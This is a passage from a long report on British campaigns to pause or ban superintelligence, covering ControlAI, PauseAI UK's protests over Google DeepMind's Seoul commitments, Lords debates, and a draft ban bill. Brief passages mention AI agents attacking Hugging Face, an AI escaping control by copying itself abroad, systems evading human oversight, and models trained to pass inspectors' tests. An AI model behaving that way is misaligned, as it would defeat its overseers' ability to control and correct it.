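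The phrase "smarter-than-human" is also loose. Computers already beat everyone at chess, and a respondent could have been thinking of anything from a better chatbot to a machine that takes over the world. Some may simply dislike AI. TechRadar's *Nearly half of us wish we could just click our fingers* reports another YouGov survey, in which 42 per cent of British adults said they would eliminate generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes pictures. People who would abolish ChatGPT will naturally support a ban on something stronger, whether or not they have thought about extinction.

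In the 2024 survey, 40 per cent of respondents had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to build superintelligence. Magyar Nemzet reports that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that people's fear of AI exceeded their experience of it, as about a third of those in the September poll had never or hardly ever used it. His explanation does not fit young adults well. They are probably among the heaviest users of generative AI, yet TechRadar reports that 55 per cent of 18-to-24-year-olds would get rid of it, more than in any older group.

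The September polls also followed a month of frightening headlines, including Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone. Almost one in four of Opinium's respondents said such warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. But YouGov had found nine months earlier, before those headlines, that three-quarters of Britons were concerned about a threat to humanity.

Politicians have more reason to ask how much voters care. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) asked adults in June about the important issues facing the country, 88 per cent named the cost of living, 78 per cent the NHS and 70 per cent the economy. Even people who worry about AI mostly worry about other things. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten were worried about its economic effects. Elena Simperl, who directs the institute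 behind that study, concluded that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" (Greenberg, *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*). Her conclusion was too broad for a study of jobs and the economy, since half the public chose a pause when Public First offered the option four months later.

Because few voters care much about superintelligence, an MP can either ignore it or sign ControlAI's statement without losing many votes.

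### Videos and paid promotion

ControlAI has attracted few viewers by itself. The videos on its own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first months of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post report. One collaboration that ControlAI paid for got 1.6 million views. An episode it sponsored of SciShow, a science programme run by the American presenter Hank Green, got 1.8 million.

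Miotti told the Post that there was a "massive awareness gap" and that people, himself included, get much of their information from online creators. By January 2026 ControlAI had worked on 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers between them. A writer from the channel Rational Animations worked with Miotti to adapt *The Compendium* into a cartoon about AI that keeps getting smarter, and ControlAI commented on several drafts of the script.

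The Post does not say what ControlAI paid. The Future of Life Institute, which has far more money, had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content. ControlAI's earlier advertising was more traditional and included the article on deepfakes that it paid a Scottish political magazine to publish.

One of the YouTube videos was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The trick is presumably the contact form. If so, the title oversells it, given how many emails it takes to win one British signature. The videos are also an inefficient way to reach British voters, because three-quarters of ControlAI's subscribers are American and have no MP to write to. Those viewers are the right audience for the group's expansion in the United States, however.

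### Objections to the publicity

David Sacks, then advising Donald Trump on AI, argued in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was not organic. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups funded by rich donors who fear AI. One such donor, Jaan Tallinn, funds ControlAI, which writes the emails that its supporters send. But those supporters are real people who chose to send them. The group is also far too small to have created the distrust that pollsters find, since its British mailing list amounts to about one adult in a thousand.

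The network's results also suggest that spending money does not easily create this kind of fear. The Post reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the cause over a decade, mostly to persuade elite institutions. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships.

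The charge of alarmism is harder to dismiss. According to the Post, which cites no survey, most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Online video also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs a separate channel about AI risk, told a gathering of creators in California that one of his videos flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it got 10 million views. The new title had some basis, since he had found the detail in an Anthropic research paper, but he chose it because it was more frightening. ControlAI could reply that its starkest word, "extinction", comes from the 2023 statement that the heads of the AI companies signed. That is a good defence of its briefings, but hardly of the 17-second trick.

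Other critics suspect that such videos help the AI companies. The blog fromjason.xyz calls talk of an AI apocalypse a strategy to eliminate freely available software and leave AI in the hands of a few billionaires, and it criticises Green for spreading such talk. The accusation fits ControlAI badly, because its ban would stop those billionaires from building superintelligence, the product they most want. But its licensing scheme would probably make it harder to give away a very powerful model.

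Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, an American non-profit, told the Post that money from both camps had polarised the field. As a result, she said, policymakers now embrace or reject AI safety as a whole, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

The clearest case of viewers not being told who was paying for a post comes from a campaign for Build American AI, which promotes the industry. Tech Oversight (2026), reproducing a WIRED article, describes two American family influencers who praised American AI in posts they labelled as advertisements, but did not say that the posts were part of the campaign. Green, by contrast, openly discussed his paid post for ControlAI with the Post.

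ControlAI's unpaid help is less visible. It briefs creators and helps them produce videos, and viewers may not realise that a campaign group helped to shape what looks like independent journalism. The Rational Animations cartoon, by contrast, ended with an open appeal to join ControlAI. In a comment on *RA x ControlAI video*, one viewer who thought the cartoon was great wished that it had ended with general advice instead, because the appeal tied viewers' trust to a single organisation. Another agreed that general advice would have dated less quickly, but asked whether the objection was really to ControlAI.

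Green, a sponsored presenter, told the Post that he takes a range of views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

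## PauseAI UK, street protest and the campaign against Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK leaves mass persuasion to organisations with more money. In *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the group's director, Joseph Miller, predicts that improvements in AI will frighten more people whatever campaigners do. He wants the group to be ready to organise them.

### Volunteers, training and lawful protest

Miller estimates that PauseAI UK's staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global, which supports the national chapters, could cover this only until the middle of 2026. About 20 volunteers worked more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 came fairly reliably to events when asked. Miller hopes for 10,000, so that any MP who deals with AI hears from a roomful of constituents. He estimated about a one-in-five chance of reaching that number with the present staff and funding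 before AI transforms the economy.

PauseAI UK starts a local group in a city when it has enough keen volunteers there. An online platform called Catalyse offers members simple tasks and then a route to bigger projects. PauseAI's guide for local organisers, which uses American examples, suggests numerical goals for a campaign, such as 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents.

Volunteers train at conferences called PauseCons. About 60 volunteers from around the world came to the first, in London in June 2025. They learned about social media, digital organising and building local communities, according to *PauseCon London 2025* (2025), and heard a talk by Connor Leahy of Conjecture. A second London conference in September 2026 added a panel of politicians and workshops on explaining catastrophic risk.

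Volunteers also visit Parliament. PauseAI UK asked them to book meetings with their MPs on 23 June 2026 to discuss a proposed bill on developers' liability for harm involving AI. Anyone whose MP had not replied could fill in a green card, a request for an immediate meeting that Parliament's staff take to the MP in the chamber. The event page listed 12 people as going. A film screening the group held in Parliament in October 2025 drew two MPs, one peer and four or five staff, fewer politicians than ControlAI's advisers meet in an ordinary month.

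PauseAI requires its protests to be peaceful and lawful. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the group does not allow civil resistance or direct action, such as blocking an entrance or disrupting a meeting. The rule goes back to the group's early days. After about 20 people protested outside the technology department in London in May 2024, ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) quoted one leader who did not feel suited to leading a movement "that isn't completely legal".

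Miller says many members had never campaigned before, and he thinks a measured tone appeals to people who avoid politics. Critics find the restraint odd in people who fear for everyone's life. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap in the wider AI safety movement between its urgency and its willingness to take drastic measures. But someone can believe the danger is extreme and still expect a road blockade to do more harm than good.

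### What Google promised in Seoul

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, still has its headquarters in King's Cross, where Miller and one other man held the first London protest in 2023. Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK was also worried about other companies but focused on Google because it was close by.

The dispute concerned a promise Google made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, has three relevant paragraphs:

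- **Paragraph I:** companies will assess a model's risks before deploying it, and should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- **Paragraph VII:** they will be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.
- **Paragraph VIII:** they will explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments", take part in assessing the risks.

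The companies also affirmed a list of good practices, including public reports on what their models can and cannot do. They accepted a deadline for publishing their general safety frameworks, but not for reporting on individual models.

Ten months later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time. The table combines dates from TIME's account and Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. A model card is a document that describes how a company built and tested a model.

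| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the model as "experimental", with no safety report |
| By 3 April | Opened it to all free users; a product director said a model card would come with the full launch |
| 16 April | Published a short model card with a brief section on safety |
| 28 April | Added a 17-page document on specific tests, which mentioned outside testers without naming them |
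| Late June | Published a longer technical report |
| Late August | Told TIME that the testers included AISI, which got the model only after its release |

The April document reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking, and nothing in it suggests that Google was hiding an alarming result. The campaigners objected to the precedent. In PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), the organisers accept that existing models could not cause mass destruction, but ask how anyone could hold companies to their word later if they broke it while the stakes were low.

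### A mock trial and a letter

On 30 June 2025, at the end of the first PauseCon, the volunteers held a mock trial of Google outside its offices. Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* reported that PauseAI had expected more than 100 people. The group called the event its biggest protest yet, though Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* later put the attendance at a few dozen.

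The protesters' immediate demands were that Google treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the governments and independent organisations that tested each model, with dates. A pause was not among these demands. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* quotes Google's reply, which agreed to none of the demands and said the company would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting".

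PauseAI UK then asked politicians to make the same three demands. Volunteers emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter with 60 signatories, since joined by three more. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The signatories range from all four Green MPs elected in 2024 to Baroness Foster, a former leader of the Democratic Unionist Party. Only 14 of the 63 are MPs; 22 sit in the Lords and 27 in the devolved legislatures, which have little say over an AI company's safety tests.

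The letter was easier for a cautious politician to sign than ControlAI's campaign statement, because its demands only concerned a promise Google had already made. It mentions extinction only as the opinion of Hinton and Bengio, and it does not ask for a pause or any new law. Miller says such modest demands can improve safety directly and also make PauseAI more credible.

Google DeepMind told TIME and Fortune that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and others had tested Gemini 2.5. It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested the model. The company had not answered when journalists asked earlier whether governments had tested it, so the letter, or TIME's questions about it, probably prompted the disclosure. For one model, this partly met the third demand, but the other two demands called for lasting rules.

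### Whether Google broke its word

The charge holds for paragraph VIII, in which Google promised to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing its models. It published no explanation for the first month, and for the next four it offered only a phrase about external testers. Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse, because the exception for sensitive information is in paragraph VII, not paragraph VIII. Google could point out that the text did not say how soon or in how much detail it had to explain. But a promise of transparency is worth little if a company can keep it long after hundreds of millions of people have started using the product.

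The accusation is weaker on the tests themselves. Google said it had tested the model before release, and the campaigners had no evidence to the contrary. Paragraph I leaves outside testing to the company's judgement. It suggests consulting a company's "home government", but the commitments define this as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Giving the model to AISI late was therefore not a breach, though Google should have disclosed it.

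The remaining part of the complaint is that the safety report was late. Google argued that an experimental release did not count as the full launch. Signatories replied that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", and they were right, since Google had already opened it to all its free users. But the Seoul text set no date for the report. A different promise supports this part of the complaint better. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the best existing models.

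Google was not unusually secretive. TIME found that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Seven weeks after releasing Grok 4, Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for it.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Miller notes that AISI received it before its release, a couple of months after the letter. Google's launch announcement in November 2025 mentioned AISI's early access and named Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The equivalent information about Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken five months to emerge. The letter may have contributed, but journalists had been pressing the company since April, and in August 2025 the EU's AI Act had begun to impose duties on developers of general-purpose models.

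### The hunger strike outside DeepMind

A week after the letter, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office. He was following the example of Guido Reichstadter, who had begun one at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on 1 September. Reichstadter had helped to found Stop AI, a group that uses civil disobedience. Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join Trazzi on the third day, according to Dazed (2025).

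In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi called on DeepMind's managers, directors and employees to do "everything in their power" to stop the race to more powerful general AI. PauseAI UK did not organise the hunger strike, though a newspaper reader could easily have taken the two for one campaign. The group knew Trazzi, and the following month it showed his documentary about a Californian AI bill at the thinly attended screening in Parliament.

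Morgan reports that neither company responded to the strikes, though Business Insider and The Verge covered them. According to Financial Express' *‘Stop AI Race’* (2026), the website of Trazzi's later campaign cites the conditional support for a pause that Hassabis expressed in January 2026. His statement was close to what the strikers wanted, but it came four months after the strikes, and a promise to stop if everyone else does doesn't require a company to do anything until everyone else agrees.

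### Marching with Pull the Plug

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with several other groups. The main partner was Pull the Plug, founded a few months earlier by Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug's *About Us* describes its members as neither against technology nor "anti-AI". They want the government to pay for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts, and to carry out the assemblies' decisions on AI.

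Estimates of the crowd vary widely. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people, and Transformer estimated 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covered the whole day, including a discussion in a church hall afterwards. A volunteer wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), which is inconsistent with all the other counts.

PauseAI demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause. Hassabis had already done so in principle, and the marchers wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to follow. Amodei has since rejected the idea, but the march got PauseAI coverage in The Independent and The Wall Street Journal.

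Miller counts the coalition as a success and says the two groups brought equal numbers, so the alliance roughly doubled the crowd. It also brought in people with different complaints. Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators who objected to AI companies copying their work, and found that data centres and their water use were among the most common worries. A government could satisfy many of these marchers by passing a copyright law or refusing planning permission for data centres, without doing anything about superintelligence. One man told MIT Technology Review (2026) that it would be very hard for anyone "to totally oppose what you're marching for". That makes it easy to recruit marchers, but it also suggests that the demand had become vague.

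Two bloggers who took part disliked the mixture for opposite reasons. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, one approved of chants about not wanting to die but thought the day was mostly about bad billionaires, and would probably avoid another march held jointly with a group they disliked. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the other, sayyesdono, heard too much "doomer" rhetoric and thought the speakers flattered the technology by calling it so powerful.

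Politicians may notice the same tension. For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), the political scientists Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians television news reports of an invented demonstration, varying features such as the size of the crowd and whether the protesters agreed with one another. Size and agreement changed the politicians' views most. A joint march draws a larger crowd, but the protesters agree less. With only a few hundred people, PauseAI UK probably gained more than it lost, because 150 marchers are easy to ignore. A larger movement would have less need of allies with different aims.

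### After the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September brought PauseAI the surge that Miller had predicted. According to *Pull the plug*, Formosa Deportiva's reprint of a Guardian report, weekly volunteer sign-ups across the 17 countries where PauseAI has groups doubled to about 100 after the attack and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. PauseAI organised protests in London, Paris and Berlin that week, but the report gives no attendance figures.

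Pull the Plug had about 300 members by then, and unlike PauseAI it favoured direct action. That autumn four of its activists protested at a technology industry dinner in a London hotel, where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. They unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out. Another member had climbed on a chair at an AI conference and made a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Hundreds also rallied outside the London headquarters of Palantir, a data company that works for armies and governments. The activists at the dinner objected that nobody had consented to the industry's building plans. PauseAI's members may share this complaint about power and democracy, but it would remain even if every AI system were safe.

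On 21 November PauseAI UK led its own march from the BBC to Downing Street, calling for a halt to developing the most advanced models. Ending the march there placed the responsibility on the government, which can bind all the companies at once. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak both put the turnout at "hundreds".

Miller had written that his protests doubled in size roughly every seven months, though he warned against taking the figure literally. At that rate, about 700 people would have marched in November. The turnout, described only as "hundreds", could have been 700 or no higher than in February, so the effect of the summer's incidents on it is uncertain. Andy Burnham passed on AISI's warning to MPs nine days after the march, though he had reason enough to do so without it.

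### Whether protest helps the lobbyists

Some campaigners hope that noisy protesters make the people who ask politely for meetings look reasonable. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, and there is some evidence for it. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with almost 2,800 participants. Those who read about a radical group in the animal rights or climate movement became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement. The effect came from the radicals' tactics rather than their more extreme aims.

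Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024) reports that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity, though something else could have caused both changes.

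However, in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme tactics such as blocking traffic won attention but reduced support for the movement that used them, because observers thought the protesters immoral and identified with them less. People who worry about AI have another reason to be cautious, since many politicians already fear looking foolish if they talk about extinction.

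These studies are an imperfect guide to the London protests because most people already knew what animal rights and climate change were, whereas many are only now hearing about superintelligence, possibly from the protesters themselves. Some research on AI covers which issues alarm people, but it doesn't measure what a march achieves. Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest, found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer. PauseAI's speakers could use that finding to choose their examples.

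PauseAI UK's marches are legal and disrupt traffic only briefly, so they are not radical in the sense these researchers tested. They are therefore unlikely to provoke much hostility, but they may also do little to make ControlAI look moderate, especially since both groups ask for drastic limits on AI. The letter to Hassabis is some evidence that lawful protest does not deter politicians. Sixty politicians, including Lord Browne, who also supports ControlAI, signed it two months after the mock trial. The letter does not show whether any politicians refused to sign because of the protests.

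Pull the Plug's interruptions and the hunger strike are closer to a radical flank, and any benefit from them would go to PauseAI UK as well as ControlAI. But that benefit would depend on the public telling the groups apart. PauseAI UK marched beside Pull the Plug in February and relied on it for about half the crowd, whereas Friends of the Earth did not share a stage with Just Stop Oil. If Pull the Plug goes from shouting at dinners to more disruptive protests, PauseAI UK may have to choose between larger marches and its reputation for obeying the law.

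## Debates, amendments and the bill to ban superintelligence

Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI also helped an MP prepare for a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, where MPs can press a minister on a subject but cannot change the law. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard, the MP thanks both men by name and says that the benefits of AI are real but so are the threats.

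By then ministers had a stock answer to questions about superintelligence. In October a peer had asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI that threatened national security. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records Baroness Lloyd of Effra's reply in November that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about such systems but that "the possibility of their development must be taken seriously". She also pointed to existing rules. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at the technology department, used the same sentence on 3 December, according to Parallel Parliament. The sentence doesn't commit the government to any action, but ministers who use it can't dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

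### Two debates in the House of Lords

The Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. Both times a peer put a question to the government, others spoke for a few minutes each, and a minister replied. Debates of this kind end without a vote.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the debate on 8 January. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he asked how ministers would keep advanced AI safe and controllable, and quoted a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about autonomous systems "which may evade human oversight and control". Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech and asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement prohibiting it. McCallum had spoken only of "potential future risks", which is a much stronger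 reason to monitor AI than to ban superintelligence.

Other speakers had different worries. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, feared that Britain was becoming dependent on American suppliers that it could not inspect or leave, and mentioned a £240 million defence contract with Palantir. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that today's language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, and asked what would happen to public services that relied on AI when the power failed. Lord Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister, supported prohibiting superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it. He also asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power stations do, an idea that Alex Sobel took up in the Commons two months later.

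Lord Leong, who answered for the government, did not say whether superintelligence threatened extinction, whether Britain would forbid it or whether ministers would seek a treaty. He said that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and that a fund of up to £15 million would support research on keeping AI controllable. He thought regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general models "a free pass". Leong replied that the government was still working out whether to regulate infrastructure, data or models, and that he personally thought it would be very difficult for one bill to cover everything. Labour's manifesto had promised a narrower law that would apply to only a handful of companies.

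Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the debate on 29 January, again with ControlAI's support. His question asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2026), but parts of his speech were milder. He urged the government to ensure that development "proceeds only in a safe and controllable manner", which strict licensing might achieve without a moratorium. Lord Stevenson, a Labour colleague, teased him for hiding the debate's real purpose behind a confusing title, and asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

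The nine peers who spoke between Hunt and the minister were almost evenly divided. Lord Strasburger, the Bishop of Hereford, Baroness Foster and Clement-Jones favoured a moratorium or a prohibition. Stevenson, Lord Tarassenko, Lord Patel and Lord Markham opposed one or thought it would not work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, called a moratorium highly desirable but did not expect one while Donald Trump was president.

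Tarassenko, who had talked to people at AISI, concluded that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He cited a Google DeepMind scale on which general AI had reached only the lowest of five levels, roughly that of an unskilled person. But he wanted the government to consult on forcing companies to open their models to AISI for testing. Patel also wanted regulation, in cooperation with other countries. Peers who rejected a ban could therefore still support the binding regulation that ControlAI calls for in its campaign statement.

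Markham, who spoke last for the Conservatives, argued that a superintelligence would be easier to build in secret than a nuclear weapon, so a one-sided moratorium might let North Korea or al-Qaeda build one first. This is unconvincing as long as the strongest models need enormous data centres, which al-Qaeda does not have. Besides, Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, not a one-sided one. Markham wanted more research on "kill switches", which Britain could then offer to the world.

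Baroness Lloyd did not mention a moratorium in her reply. She said she could not speculate about legislation before the government announced it, and described AISI's work and Britain's part in international bodies. She ended by arguing that a competitive British AI industry would "keep us safest of all". That makes sense if the main danger is dependence on foreign technology, as Kidron feared, but another country competing to build advanced AI adds to the danger if nobody can control a superintelligence.

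The speeches clearly drew on ControlAI's briefings. Fairfax, Hunt, Foster and Baroness Ritchie all thanked the group or its advisers. Goldsmith and Clement-Jones quoted Dario Amodei's "3 per cent" remark, and Foster explained that AI is grown, not built. García Martínez uses both points in her meetings. The ministers' answers showed no such influence. When Baroness Berger raised the subject on 3 February, Leong again listed the international organisations through which Britain worked (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

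### A power to switch off data centres

In March 2026 Sobel proposed new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the government's bill to protect essential services from cyberattacks. According to ControlAI, which worked with him on the text, the clause would let the secretary of state order data centres in Britain to shut down, as a last resort, during "AI security and operational emergencies". An operational emergency might be a serious fault or an attack, so a minister could presumably act without proving that anyone had built a superintelligence.

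The clause also provided for a report on superintelligence, which is probably why a measure about data centres had to define the term. The definition is strict, since a system would apparently have to threaten all three of national security, human oversight and international stability. Foster had spoken in January of systems "compromising our national security and upending international stability", so the wording very likely came from ControlAI's briefings.

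A shutdown power can attract people who would never vote for a ban, as Markham's speech shows. It places little burden on developers until a minister uses it, and people can support it without deciding whether superintelligence is near. Sobel argued for it on grounds of sovereignty and told The Telegraph that a superintelligence beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts".

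However, using the power could be very disruptive, because data centres also run hospital records, bank payments and government websites. A mistaken order might do more damage than the fault that prompted it, so a minister might hesitate for too long. The power would also apply only in Britain, and an AI capable of escaping its developers might already have copied itself to computers abroad. These are reasons to plan carefully for a shutdown, with backup services and regular practice, but they don't show that Britain is better off without the power.

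Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that members of the House of Lords proposed their own amendments. Clement-Jones proposed a version of the shutdown power, which the government rejected in September, the same month it refused to support Sobel's bill.

### The draft bill and its definition

In December 2025, Sobel called in LabourList for a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI wrote such a bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It had a complete text online by May 2026.

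An MP can introduce a bill under the Ten Minute Rule with only a title and publish the text later, so the version before Parliament may differ from ControlAI's draft. Parliament's calendar leaves "Security" out of the bill's title. The definition that Pinsent Masons quoted in September has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities", so at least one word changed over the summer, and others may have too.

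Part 1 of the May draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which includes all of today's chatbots. Such a system counts as a superintelligence if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities as they do their work: the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The list does not include the courts or Parliament, and the definition does not refer to how intelligent the system is.

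ControlAI's earlier brief for a British regulator relied on licences and thresholds for computing power. The draft bill has neither, and does not mention AISI. It gives most of the powers to the home secretary, who may delegate enforcement to another public body. This suits a campaign that describes superintelligence as a security threat, but the government's experts on AI models work at AISI, under the technology department.

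### Crimes and precursors

Part 2 would make it a crime to intentionally develop a superintelligence or help someone else do so, to recklessly risk doing either, or to deploy or operate a finished system. Developers could not defend themselves by showing that they hoped to cure diseases, followed a voluntary safety code or were mainly researching something else. The rules would also bind government departments, including the Ministry of Defence.

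Most of the practical restrictions concern precursors, which Part 3 regulates in three different ways.

| Precursor | Listed in the draft | Main rule | Maximum penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers must record who uses it, how much and, if known, for what; all suppliers must report suspected crimes | A civil penalty, or two years in prison for deliberately concealing information |
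| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, obtaining money, developing dangerous technology | Developers must take precautions against material improvements | A fine set by regulations |
| Accelerants | AI that carries out AI research | Nobody may intentionally work on it | Life in prison |

A skill counts only if the system can use it independently. Under the draft, a system still counts as independent if a person merely carries out its instructions or approves them as a formality. The home secretary would have to explain to Parliament what dangers each precaution addressed and why it went no further than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months. These are sensible safeguards for a law that depends so heavily on ministerial regulations.

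The listed skills are very broad. "Financial resource acquisition" means obtaining enough money, credit or revenue to pay for infrastructure, staff, services or other resources. An AI that ran a modestly successful online shop could do that. Developers would also have to manage unlisted abilities that might improve a listed one, such as programming. An AI that writes better code will probably also be better at finding weaknesses in other people's code. A strict home secretary could therefore restrict coding assistants, which are among the industry's most useful products.

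The rule on accelerants may be easier to avoid. It applies when an AI determines or materially influences the aims or methods of AI research and no human has approved them before each important stage. The section on skills disregards approval given as a formality, but the section on accelerants has no such wording, so a company might stay within the law by employing someone to approve every stage without reviewing it. ControlAI could fix this by adding the same phrase to the section on accelerants.

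### Inspectors, fines and prison

Under Part 4, an individual who develops or deploys a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with a further fine for each day it continued. Both figures match those in the Online Safety Act, so companies operating in Britain already face fines on this scale.

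A court would also have to order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of everything relevant to the crime, including the model, its training data and the computers. The draft makes no exception for equipment that belongs to someone else, so a court could order the destruction of chips that a cloud provider had rented out in good faith.

Anybody partly responsible for a company's offence would also be guilty of it. That could include a junior engineer as well as the chief executive, although the judge would have to consider seniority when sentencing. To avoid conviction, they would have to show that they did not intend to contribute to the offence, could not reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. To encourage openness, the draft promises protection for whistle-blowers and for developers who report accidents. But the offences would take effect three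 months after the bill became law, while the home secretary would have six months to set up the protection. If an engineer discovered a problem after the offences took effect but before the protection was in place, they would have good reason not to report it.

Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems, and could stop the company from watching the tests. This last power is useful because a developer that knew what the tests contained could train its next model to pass them. The home secretary could suspend particular work by notice if a breach of the law seemed likely and the work might contribute to a superintelligence. An emergency direction could stop even a company that had done nothing wrong, if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level of skill.

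The draft limits the emergency power more tightly than the ordinary one. An emergency direction lasts for at most six months, and the home secretary must give Parliament reasons for renewing it. A suspension notice lasts for whatever period it specifies, with no maximum. The draft creates no right of appeal against either, so a company would have to seek judicial review, in which judges consider only whether a decision was lawful.

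The May text also contains mistakes that parliamentary drafters would have to correct. The provision setting the fine for ignoring precautions refers to the wrong subsection, which requires the home secretary to review the official assessment. The definition of an AI working with "material autonomy" refers to itself. These mistakes are common in drafts and easy to fix, but courts interpret criminal laws strictly, and a defence lawyer would use any left in the law.

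### The duty to seek a treaty

Part 5 would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. Britain would have to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject in each half of the year and work with the other members of the Five Eyes, its intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The home secretary would have to report to Parliament on the negotiations every year.

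No law can make other countries agree, so the government would only have to try to reach an agreement. A minister could meet this duty by holding two unproductive meetings a year, though MPs could complain each time a report came out. The government would also have to prepare for the possibility that someone built a superintelligence anywhere in the world, and test those plans every six months. These preparations would be worth making even if the rest of the bill failed.

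Part 6 limits the crimes to work done in Britain, but work counts if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place there. Google DeepMind probably could not avoid the law by training a model on American computers if its researchers in King's Cross designed and directed the work, but a laboratory that did everything in California would commit no offence.

### Two tests of the definition

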